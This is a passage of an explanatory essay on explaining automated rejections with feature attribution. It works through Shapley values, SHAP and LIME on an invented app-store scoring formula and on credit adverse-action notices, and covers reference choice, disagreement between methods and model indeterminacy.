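The labels also don't record why an app disappeared. Mohsen and colleagues assumed that every missing app had violated Google's policies, though they acknowledged that owners sometimes withdraw their own apps. Wang and colleagues had earlier compared the store in 2015 and 2017, found that more than half of the apps had gone, and called it "nearly impossible" to check whether a developer had withdrawn a given app. They could rule out only about 4,200 apps that the same developer had republished under a new technical name, as happened with the Opera Mini browser. The remaining 791,138 removals had no confirmed cause.

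Dobles Montalvan and colleagues later compared the Groningen labels with the results of two malware-scanning tools. Among the removed apps that both tools most clearly identified as risky, apps with suspect labels appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate. This is consistent with many of the suspect removals being voluntary, but doesn't prove that they were, because an app can break a rule against spam without containing malware.

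A feature that mainly predicts voluntary withdrawals could therefore rank highly without having anything to do with Google's rules.

*Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) used information from Apple's store listings to identify removed apps with an F1 score of 83%. This score combines the share of a model's warnings that are right with the share of removals it catches. Using only information available six days before the removal, the best model still reached 79.3%. This could help a store find suspicious apps sooner, but it is of little use to a developer before submission because it relies on signals from apps already on sale.

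### Explaining an imitation of the store

Even with perfect labels, the Groningen model would be an imitation of Google's decisions, built by outsiders who could not see how Google made them. An accurate explanation of the model's decisions can therefore be wrong about how the store makes its own.

Suppose that in the invented store's market, the publishers with many low-download apps all use a free email address, and nobody else does. An outsider who can't see how many apps each publisher has could build a model that uses the email address instead of M, and it would predict every decision correctly. But if the developer of the rejected app relied on this model for an explanation, she would conclude that her email address counted against her. If she stopped using a free address, her score in the outsider's model would fall, but the store would still give her app 75.

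In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a model can reproduce another's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that its own model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

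Her argument shows only that ProPublica's method could not settle whether COMPAS treats people fairly. The secrecy of COMPAS is a large part of the reason. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) attributes faulty arguments like ProPublica's to this lack of transparency. App developers similarly turn to imitations of the store's system because the store won't show them the real one.

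Outsiders can at least imitate COMPAS by training a model on its actual scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) did this, trained a second model on whether people reoffended, and compared the two models. Where they differed, one possible explanation was that COMPAS used information missing from the researchers' data. The Groningen researchers had no scores from Google and could learn only from whether each app was later present or absent. They also lacked information that Google can use. Their features come from an app's store listing and its configuration file. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues point out that two apps can look identical in such data and behave very differently once installed.

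Newer types of model have the same problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether findings about language models that anyone can inspect also hold for closed ones. It compares models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families on four classification benchmarks, and finds that models with similar predictions can still differ sharply in which parts of the input caused them. A developer who used an open model to explain why a store's closed model rejected her app could therefore get the wrong reasons, even if both models rejected it.

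### Where a global ranking is useful

An organisation can use global importance to check that its own model works properly. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this with a hospital model that predicted how long surgical procedures would take, by deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error gave no sign of a problem, but a chart of how much one room's label added to the error showed clearly when the swap began. The same method uncovered a real fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

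Global importance can also guide general advice before anyone applies. In the invented store, the most useful single piece of advice for developers as a group would be to include a privacy policy. If everyone did, the rejection rate would fall from about 46% to about 24%. The store knows from its formula that P raises the score and by how much. An outsider with only a ranking would first have to find out whether P raises or lowers the score. But the advice doesn't help the developer whose app already has a policy, so it can't replace an explanation of her rejection.

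A ranking can expose features that a model should not use. If an applicant's age ranks near the top for a hiring model, the employer has an obvious reason to investigate. But a low rank does not show that a feature is acceptable. The number of low-download apps a publisher has comes last in the invented store's ranking, yet it is the sole cause of about 13% of rejections. An auditor who thought it unfair to judge an app by its publisher's other products would have to look at individual decisions to find these rejections.

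## Computing the reasons for one rejection with SHAP and LIME

To explain one rejection, an organisation has to work out how much each of the applicant's feature values raised or lowered her score. This takes only subtraction if the model adds up points. SHAP and LIME are meant for models in which the effect of one feature can depend on another.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Many lenders use scorecards, which give an applicant points for each feature and add them up. Suppose a lender gives up to 75 points for a good payment record, up to 45 for time in the current job and up to 40 for few recent credit applications, and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant who gets 15, 20 and 35 points has a total of 70 and is rejected. She lost 60 points on her payment record, 25 on her job and 5 on her credit applications, so the lender can list the reasons for her rejection in that order.

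*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, calls this method "points below maximum" and describes it as an industry standard. They work for Equifax, a credit reporting agency that also sells scoring models. When a score comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature one fixed weight, the lender multiplies each feature's weight by the gap between the applicant's value and the best-scoring value. The lender then ranks the results and reports the top four or five.

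FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis by a US nonprofit, lists the maximum as a third common reference input, beside the two averages in the commentary on Regulation B. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the declined applicant with an approved one. A feature with weight b then contributes b(x_D − x_A), where x_D and x_A are the declined and approved applicants' values.

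The method works even when a feature's effect is not linear, as long as the points for one feature don't depend on any other feature. For example, if a model gives many points for income up to $50,000 and few for income above that, the lender can still look up both applicants' income points and subtract.

Without its last term, the invented app store's formula would be 10 + 40P + 30S + 25M, a scorecard of this kind. The rejected app would score 65, and an app with no flags would score 10. The SMS request would account for 30 points of the difference, the publisher's other apps for 25 and the privacy policy for none.

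### Points that two features add together

The store's full formula has the extra term 10·S·M, so an SMS request adds 40 points to the rejected app's score, compared with 30 for an ordinary publisher's app. The rejected app scores 75, which is 65 more than the app with no flags, and the two obvious ways of dividing those 65 points both fail.

One way is to start with the rejected app and remove each flag on its own. Removing the SMS request lowers the score by 40, to 35, and removing the publisher flag lowers it by 35, to 40. These drops add up to 75 because each includes the extra 10 points. The other way is to start with no flags and add each one on its own. The SMS request raises the score by 30 and the publisher flag raises it by 25. These increases add up to 55 because neither includes the extra 10 points.

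Some lenders have explained models by removing one feature at a time, a technique known as "drop one". Zest AI, which sells credit models to lenders, rejects this technique in *Model Explainability* (2025) because it can't account for interactions between features.

Nair and colleagues average the two measurements. For two features, the contribution of the first is

E₁ = ½ {[f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]}

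where f is the score, the first letter in each bracket shows whose value the first feature takes (D for the declined applicant, A for the approved one), and the second letter does the same for the second feature. The SMS request therefore gets ½(40 + 30) = 35 points and the publisher flag gets ½(35 + 25) = 30. Together they make 65.

### The Shapley value

The same idea extends to any number of features. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a coalition's gains among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase, and averages each member's credits over all possible orders. For a rejected application, the members are the features, and a feature "joins" when its value changes from the reference case's to the applicant's.

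The store has three features, which can switch in six orders:

| Order of switching | Added by P | Added by S | Added by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, M | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| P, M, S | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| S, P, M | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| S, M, P | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| M, P, S | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| M, S, P | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| Average | 0 | 35 | 30 |

P adds nothing in any order because both apps have a privacy policy. The three averages sum to 65, which is 75 − 10.

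The general formula gives the same result without listing every order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and A is a set of features that have already switched. The sum runs over every set A that leaves out i. v(A) is the score of a mixed case that has the applicant's values for the features in A and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in A come before i.

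For the SMS request, A can be empty, contain only P, contain only M, or contain both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the increases are 30, 30, 40 and 40, so the sum is 10 + 5 + 6.7 + 13.3 = 35.

A mathematical argument for this formula over others is that only Shapley values meet three requirements that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the work that introduced SHAP. First, the attributions must add up to the difference in scores. Second, a feature that is missing from the case must get an attribution of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

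The requirements are reasonable, but they concern how to divide a score and don't mention rejections or reasons. The Shapley value assigns 5 of the 10 joint points to the SMS request and 5 to the publisher flag because it gives every order of adding the features equal weight. The store's formula doesn't show that each is responsible for half.

### SHAP for models with many features

The number of mixed cases doubles with each added feature. The store's three features give 8 cases, while the 37 features in the developer model of Mohsen and colleagues would give about 137 billion. Nair and colleagues consider the full calculation feasible up to about 20 features, or roughly a million cases. With more features, software has to approximate the result or take advantage of the model's structure.

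SHAP also usually replaces the single reference case with an average. Lundberg and Lee define v(A) as the expected score given only the applicant's values for the features in A. With no features known, this is the model's average score, and the attributions explain the difference between that average and the applicant's score. Strictly, the unknown features should take values typical of applicants who share the known ones. If the applicant is known to be a surgeon but her income is unknown, the calculation should use surgeons' incomes. Such conditional averages are hard to estimate, so many implementations assume that the features are independent and use incomes from the whole dataset.

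One approximation samples feature orders at random. The program picks an order, takes a case from the data, switches that case's features to the applicant's values one at a time in that order, and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this many times and averages the changes for each feature.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. It creates mixed cases, gets the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula in which each input is 1 if a feature has the applicant's value and 0 if it doesn't. The fit gives the most weight to mixed cases in which almost none or almost all of the features have the applicant's values. This weighting makes the fitted numbers equal the Shapley values. The fit must also match the starting score and the applicant's score exactly. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than random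 orders for similar accuracy.

For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP avoids sampling. Suppose a tree splits apps on the SMS request and then on the publisher flag. If the publisher is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. If 10% of the apps with an SMS request and a privacy policy came from a flagged publisher, the expected score would be 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 40 = 43.5.

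Repeating this for every set of features would take as long as before. According to Lundberg and colleagues, Tree SHAP moves down the tree once, tracking the proportion of all possible sets that would reach each leaf, or end point. It then adds up the results for all the trees, which works because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than doubling with each added feature. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents a later algorithm that computes exact values in linear time.

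The "exact" algorithm computes Shapley values without sampling error, but its results still depend on an assumption about unknown features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes averages that respect the relationships between features from averages that ignore them. The two give the same values in general only if the features are independent, which is rare in credit data.

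### LIME, step by step

LIME instead builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case, and uses the simple model as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure.

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing random selections of these parts.
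3. Run the original model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls quickly with its distance from the original case.
5. Choose a small number of parts that best predict the outputs, and fit a weighted linear formula to them. The numbers in this formula are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Their best-known example is a model that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

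LIME's simple model may also imitate the original model poorly. Nair and colleagues argue that LIME is unsuitable for credit denials when the declined and approved applicants are far apart, because a straight line that fits well near one may fit badly near the other. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb and don't produce Shapley values, so the contributions it assigns to features may not add up to the score.

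### Slopes and contributions

Each coefficient in a linear formula is a slope, which shows how much the score changes when a feature changes. This differs from the feature's contribution, which is how much its actual value added to this applicant's score. The difference is easy to miss. For example, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review, describes the coefficients of LIME's linear model as attribution scores.

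The store has only eight possible apps, so an analyst can fit a linear formula to all of them without sampling. With equal weights, the best fit is

score ≈ 7.5 + 40P + 35S + 30M

It is a good imitation, never off by more than 2.5 points, and it gives the rejected app 72.5 instead of 75. But P has the largest slope, so an analyst who listed the slopes as reasons would put a missing privacy policy first, even though the app has one.

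Giving nearby apps more weight doesn't help. If the weight halves with each feature that differs from the rejected app, the slopes become 40, 36.7 and 31.7, in the same order. Limiting the explanation to two features would make the explanation worse, because the fit would keep the privacy policy and the SMS request and drop the publisher flag, which did raise the score.

To turn a slope into a contribution, the analyst multiplies it by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value:

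| Feature | Slope | Rejected app minus reference app | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing privacy policy (P) | 40 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| SMS request (S) | 35 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 35 |
| Many low-download apps (M) | 30 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 30 |

The results match the Shapley values here because the only interaction is between two features and all eight applications count equally. With the unequal weights, the results would be 36.7 and 31.7, which add up to more than 65.

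Lundberg and Lee give the corresponding rule that, for linear models with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income gets zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear formula, but each input records whether a feature is set to the reference value or the applicant's value, so the slopes are already contributions.

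The original form of LIME avoids this mistake in a different way, by removing only parts that are present, so a word that does not appear in a text can't be listed as a reason. The danger arises when someone fits the formula to raw features, as in the example, and copies the slopes into a notice. The slope of 40 doesn't explain the developer's rejection, but it is still useful to her as a warning that her score would rise by 40 if she removed her privacy policy.

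### From attributions to a list of reasons

After computing attributions, a lender still has to turn them into a few phrases. It usually sorts the features, discards any that helped the applicant, combines those that measure much the same thing, keeps up to four and matches each to a reason code.

The attributions should come from the model that made the decision. McBurnett and colleagues tried explaining a neural network with a logistic regression that used the same features. For 95% of the consumers they evaluated, the two models produced different reasons or a different order. For one consumer, debts in collection lowered the network's score most, but the logistic regression ranked credit card use first, which was not among the network's top four reasons. Equifax sells the network, so the company has an interest in this result.

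Nair and colleagues work through the whole process with simulated credit card data. Their model is also a neural network and uses ten features. They decline anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 25%, and their reference is a favorable profile with a probability of 1.6%. They attribute the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, because models of this kind are usually simpler on that scale. The table shows their results for two declined applicants, with related features grouped. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

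| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Overdue accounts and amounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The higher-risk applicant has negative numbers for her balances and her use of credit. Both lowered her risk score slightly compared with the reference profile, so a notice that gave either as a reason for her rejection would be false. The remaining possible reasons are her overdue accounts and the length of her credit history.

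Grouping makes her notice more informative. Before grouping, her four largest attributions were for accounts 30 days overdue, the amount overdue, the length of her credit history and a second count of overdue accounts. In a notice with one line per feature, three of the four lines would have been about overdue debt.

Lenders can group features before or after computing the attributions. Nair and colleagues group them before, by switching all the features in a group at once. In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the American lending company Upstart describes its own practice of adding up the SHAP values of individual features within predefined groups and ranking the groups by their adverse impact. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that grouping before and grouping after generally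 give different numbers. For the higher-risk applicant, the separate attributions for overdue payments add up to 4.546, close to the joint figure of 4.476, but those for her balances add up to −0.173, about half the joint figure.

Switching a group as one unit also helps avoid scoring impossible applicants. Credit use is the balance divided by the credit limit, so replacing the balance alone would make the applicant's figures contradict each other. The model's score for such an applicant is a weak basis for a reason.

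A lender that can list up to four reasons may list fewer. The applicant with the lower risk has four positive numbers, but listing all four would present her balances and credit use as among the main reasons for her denial, although together they account for less than 5% of the gap. Nair and colleagues list only two, credit history and inquiries, which seems much closer to what Regulation B means by principal reasons.

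The last step is to match each group to a phrase. FinRegLab reports that lenders often combine detailed codes into broader categories, sometimes taken from the sample list in the regulation. Broader categories make notices simpler and more consistent and lower the risk of revealing something a competitor could use, but they also remove detail. For example, "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" could stand for a single late payment or years of default.

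A phrase can also get the direction wrong. High balances usually count against an applicant, but in a complex model, low balances may count against some people. Upstart describes a score that checks whether a phrase such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's own figures, and chooses another if it doesn't. It also treats missing data separately, so an applicant who gave no savings figure is told that the information was missing rather than that her savings were too small.

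Nair et al. and McBurnett et al. prefer to prevent the problem by constraining the model so that, for example, more overdue debt can never improve a score. McBurnett et al. found an unconstrained network in which more overdue debt did improve the score. Such a constraint makes the reasons easier to believe, but it has to be in place before the lender uses the model. Checking the phrase afterward does not correct a model that behaves strangely.

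The store sorts the rejected app's attributions, drops the privacy policy because it contributed nothing, and has two unrelated features left. The notice would list the SMS request and then the publisher's other apps. The attributions don't show whether changing these features would get the app accepted.

These steps cover only reasons that come from the model. FinRegLab notes that lenders keep separate codes for fixed rules. A lender that only applies a cutoff to a purchased credit score will probably rely on the reason codes supplied with that score.

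### Choices that the calculation leaves open

A lender that follows all these steps still has to choose a reference input. Nair and colleagues say their method works with any approved reference and mention several, including a profile of median values and the closest point at which the applicant would have qualified. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the Wells Fargo method and favor a reference close to the approval line. They argue that a notice should explain why the lender declined an applicant instead of approving her, and should direct her to where she fell short of qualifying. A reference far above the line is less useful for this, and the favorable profile in the example above is very far above it, with a risk of 1.6% against a limit of 25%.

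The lender also has to choose whether to attribute the log-odds or the probability. Features that add up in log-odds still interact in probabilities, because the same rise in log-odds changes a probability near 50% much more than one near zero. Attributing the probability would therefore bring back the problem of joint effects, even for a logistic regression.

After grouping features, the lender must still decide what to name as the reason for the rejection. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a large attribution for revolving credit, such as credit cards, does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. Naming the whole group is vague, but the calculation doesn't support picking one feature without further work.

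Because Shapley values divide joint effects equally, they can keep an important feature off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The short history and heavy use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

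Ranking features by how much correcting each one alone would improve the score would fix this case, but it fails in another. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if an applicant has either of two problems, and she has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both features zero, while the Shapley value gives each 2. In the app store, the choice of method doesn't matter because the SMS request comes first either way, with 35 points or 40. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't say how to rank features that act together, so the lender has to choose a method, and the applicant won't see that it made a choice.

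## Why different methods and settings give different reasons

Two lenders could correctly run the same model on the same applicant and still send her different reasons. Some of the difference comes from the question each lender asked, especially whom it compared her with. The rest is closer to chance, because SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, and a lender that retrained its model would probably get somewhat different attributions.

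### The reference input

The rejected app scores 65 points more than an app with no flags. The SMS request accounts for 35 of those points and the publisher's other apps for 30. A second comparison app has no privacy policy, requests SMS access and comes from an ordinary publisher (P = 1, S = 1, M = 0). It scores 80, which is 5 points more than the rejected app. Both apps request SMS access, so the request gets 0. The flag for the publisher's other apps gets +35 and the privacy policy gets −40, which adds up to the difference of −5. SMS access was the top reason in the first comparison but is not a reason in the second, although neither the rejected app nor the formula has changed.

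| Reference input | Its score | Privacy policy (P) | SMS request (S) | Publisher's other apps (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App with no flags | 10 | 0 | +35 | +30 |
| Average of all submissions | 29 | −12 | +30.2 | +27.7 |
| No privacy policy, SMS request, ordinary publisher | 80 | −40 | 0 | +35 |
| Privacy policy, no SMS request, many low-download apps | 35 | 0 | +40 | 0 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The store also rejects the app that scores 80, so a comparison with that app only explains why one rejected app scored slightly lower than another. A developer who wants to know why the store rejected her app needs a comparison with apps it accepted.

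The average of all applicants suits an analyst who wants to know what is unusual about a case, but it tends to hide common problems. If 90% of submissions requested SMS access instead of 15%, the request's attribution would fall from 30.2 to about 3.6, even though the request alone would still be enough to get an app rejected.

A lender that compares her with accepted applicants still has to decide which ones. (The invented store has no such choice, because only apps with no flags pass.) Take again the scorecard with a pass mark of 100, on which the rejected applicant got 15 points for her payment record, 20 for time in the job and 35 for few recent credit applications. Suppose that all applicants average 45, 25 and 20, while those who barely passed average 30, 42 and 30. She then loses these points:

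| Compared with | Payment record | Time in job | Recent credit applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 60 | 25 | 5 |
| The average applicant | 30 | 5 | −15 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 15 | 22 | −5 |

Her payment record ranks first in two of the comparisons, and her time in the job ranks first in the other. Regulation B's commentary allows both averages, so the lender could lawfully put either reason first. The barely approved group seems the best choice for a rejection notice, for the reasons Shanklin and colleagues give for using a reference near the approval line.

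Nair and colleagues consider the nearest point at which the applicant would have qualified to be the most favorable reference from her point of view, but they note that the approval line is itself estimated from data. Each applicant would also get a different reference, which a lender might struggle to explain to its customers.

### Features that move together

SHAP's results also depend on whether the software keeps or breaks the correlations between features when it fills in the unknown ones.

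Suppose again that publishers with many low-download apps all use a free email address and nobody else does. The store records the address, but its formula gives it no weight. If the software breaks the correlation and uses the average submission as the reference, the email address gets 0 and the publisher flag gets 27.7. If it keeps the correlation, learning about the email address reveals as much as learning about the publisher's other apps, so the two share the credit at 13.2 each. The store might then name the email address as a reason, although the developer could change it without changing her score.

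Breaking correlations therefore seems safer for a notice that must list factors the system actually scored, while keeping them suits an auditor who wants to know which recorded facts carry information about the score. But breaking them can produce applicants with impossible combinations of features, which lenders try to avoid by switching related features as a group.

### Sampling noise

Random sampling can change the top reason even in a model with three features. The program gives the extra 10 points to either the SMS request or the publisher flag, whichever it adds second. If it tried only one random order, it would rank the publisher flag as the top reason half of the time. With ten random orders, this would happen in about one run in 18, and with 100 it would almost never happen.

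Using more samples solves this problem but takes more computing time. Keeping the same random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, only makes the program repeat the same chance result. The reference can also add noise if the program averages over a random sample of applicants instead of the full data.

### When methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

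The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. On a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on the defendant dataset, which has seven. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression.

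Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Four of them use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure these slopes, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients measure something closer to each feature's contribution to the output. The methods within each pair agreed closely, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. An issuer explaining a rejection needs contributions, so it can disregard plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

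In practice, people seldom resolve disagreements between methods by asking what each one measures. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less, which lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. This would spare a lender some choices between conflicting reasons for a rejection. However, two methods can agree and both be misleading, for example if they compare the applicant with the same unsuitable reference.

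### Equally accurate models

The reasons can also change when a company retrains its model, even if the new version is just as accurate. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often this happens. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 copies of the best model, changing only the random seed. They also took the 36 most accurate models from a wider search across model types and settings. They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people and checked whether pairs of models agreed on which three features had the largest values and whether each feature raised or lowered the person's risk.

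| Dataset | Top three differ when only the seed changes | Top three differ when type or settings can also change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed credit card payments | 51.1% | 79.4% |
| Serious loan delinquency | 35.6% | 59.9% |
| Drivers' insurance claims | 43.4% | 76.6% |

These figures use a sample of 100 people as the reference. When the reference was a single average person, all six figures were higher, and the first rose to 72.1%. The choice of reference therefore affects both what the reasons are and how stable they are.

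Outright contradictions, where one of the top three features switched between raising and lowering someone's risk, were less common. The chance of one was at most 2.4% when only the seed changed, and ranged from 11.1% to 36.5% when the type or settings could change too. The results cover both accepted and rejected people and include features that helped them, so they don't directly measure how often a rejection notice would change.

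A lender can't find the unstable explanations by looking for borderline predictions. In two of the datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the models disagreed about a person's risk and how much they disagreed about the reasons.

The original reasons may still faithfully describe the model that rejected the applicant, even if their order depends partly on a random seed. But Brunet and colleagues warn that explanations may have little value to people, or even harm them, without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use. An applicant might spend a year addressing the top reason, then be assessed by a retrained model that gives it much less weight.

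*The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of research on equally good models, identifies their differing interpretations as one of the field's two main themes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that some of this disagreement is unavoidable, and checked the proof with the software Lean. If two features are strongly correlated and about equally important, some good models will rely more on one and some on the other. A feature ranking that describes each model correctly must therefore change from model to model. Using the same ranking for all of them means either misdescribing some models or ranking the two features as tied.

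In a simulation of a lender with 10,000 applications and 25 models, 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants would have received a different top reason from at least one of the models. That figure probably overstates the effect on real notices, because five of the eight features were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. A lender that put all five under one reason code would avoid the most common change in top reason, which was between salary and bonus.

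Two features can be correlated without swapping ranks when a model is retrained. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a lending platform, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features, all with stable rankings. A borrower's age and length of credit history were strongly correlated, but age mattered about three times as much. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order flipped in more than 10% of retrained models. These rankings were of each feature's overall importance to the model, and the researchers argue that rankings for individuals are on average at least as unstable.

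Their remedy is to average the attributions over many models and report ties where the order remains unclear. In the simulation, averaging over 25 models gave every denied applicant a stable top reason, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases. If a lender makes its decisions with only one of those models, the averaged reasons may not be the ones that counted in the decision. The lender can solve this by also basing its decisions on the average of the models' scores. The SHAP values of an averaged score are the averages of the models' SHAP values, so the reasons would then match the decision. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also finds that combining models brings their explanations closer together.

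Choices about the training data can matter as much as the choice of model. In bail decisions, nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have turned up for trial. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several ways of handling these cases and finds that the choice changes how the models decide and can affect the results as much as the type of model, or more. App stores have a similar problem with apps that vanished for unknown reasons. A model trained with all of them labeled as violations may learn different reasons from one trained without the doubtful ones.

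Predictive accuracy can't always show which of these models gives the right explanation. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), if incompatible accounts of something unobserved fit the recorded data equally well, collecting more data of the same kind will not help choose between them. For the apps, choosing between explanations would require finding out why the apps disappeared.

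### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even a perfectly stable attribution may not show an applicant what would happen if she changed the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) for methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average reference score. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

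Suppose two models each give an applicant a risk score of 50 at her income of $40,000, and would give her 20 at the reference income of $60,000. Her income gets an attribution of 30 points in both models. In the first, the score falls steadily between the two incomes, so a $5,000 raise would lower it to 42.5. In the second, the score rises to 55 at $45,000 before falling to 20, so the same raise would hurt her.

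The proof generalizes this trick. For any attribution and any behavior near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting its scores further from the applicant until they produce that attribution. So no rule for reading the attribution can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the score responds to nearby changes.

The result holds only if the feature has a range of nearby values to move to and some of the reference cases lie outside that range. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to bend as in the example, which includes most neural networks. The invented store doesn't meet these conditions because its features are only yes or no. A linear model doesn't meet them either, and anyone who knows the reference can work out its slope from the attribution. A rule that more income may never raise the risk score would exclude the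 second model in the example, so the applicant would know the direction of the effect but not its size.

The theorem is also about guarantees, so it doesn't show that SHAP is usually wrong. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tried to predict from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

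These experiments probably make SHAP look worse than it needs to. The researchers took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading can fail even for a linear model. For example, a low income can add to a person's risk score, but raising that income would normally lower the score. Integrated Gradients did better when the reference was the minimum value of every feature, which removes this confusion because nobody is below the minimum. The theorem doesn't depend on the researchers' reading, because it covers every possible rule for interpreting attributions.

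Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. These tests require access to the model, which a lender has but an applicant with only the list of reasons does not.

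### When the issuer picks the list

When a decision has several defensible explanations, a data scientist debugging the model can look at all of them, but a rejected applicant sees only the one the issuer chose. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable where the two sides have opposing interests. An issuer that expects a complaint has an incentive to give reasons that are hard to challenge. It can influence those reasons without falsifying anything, through the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary.

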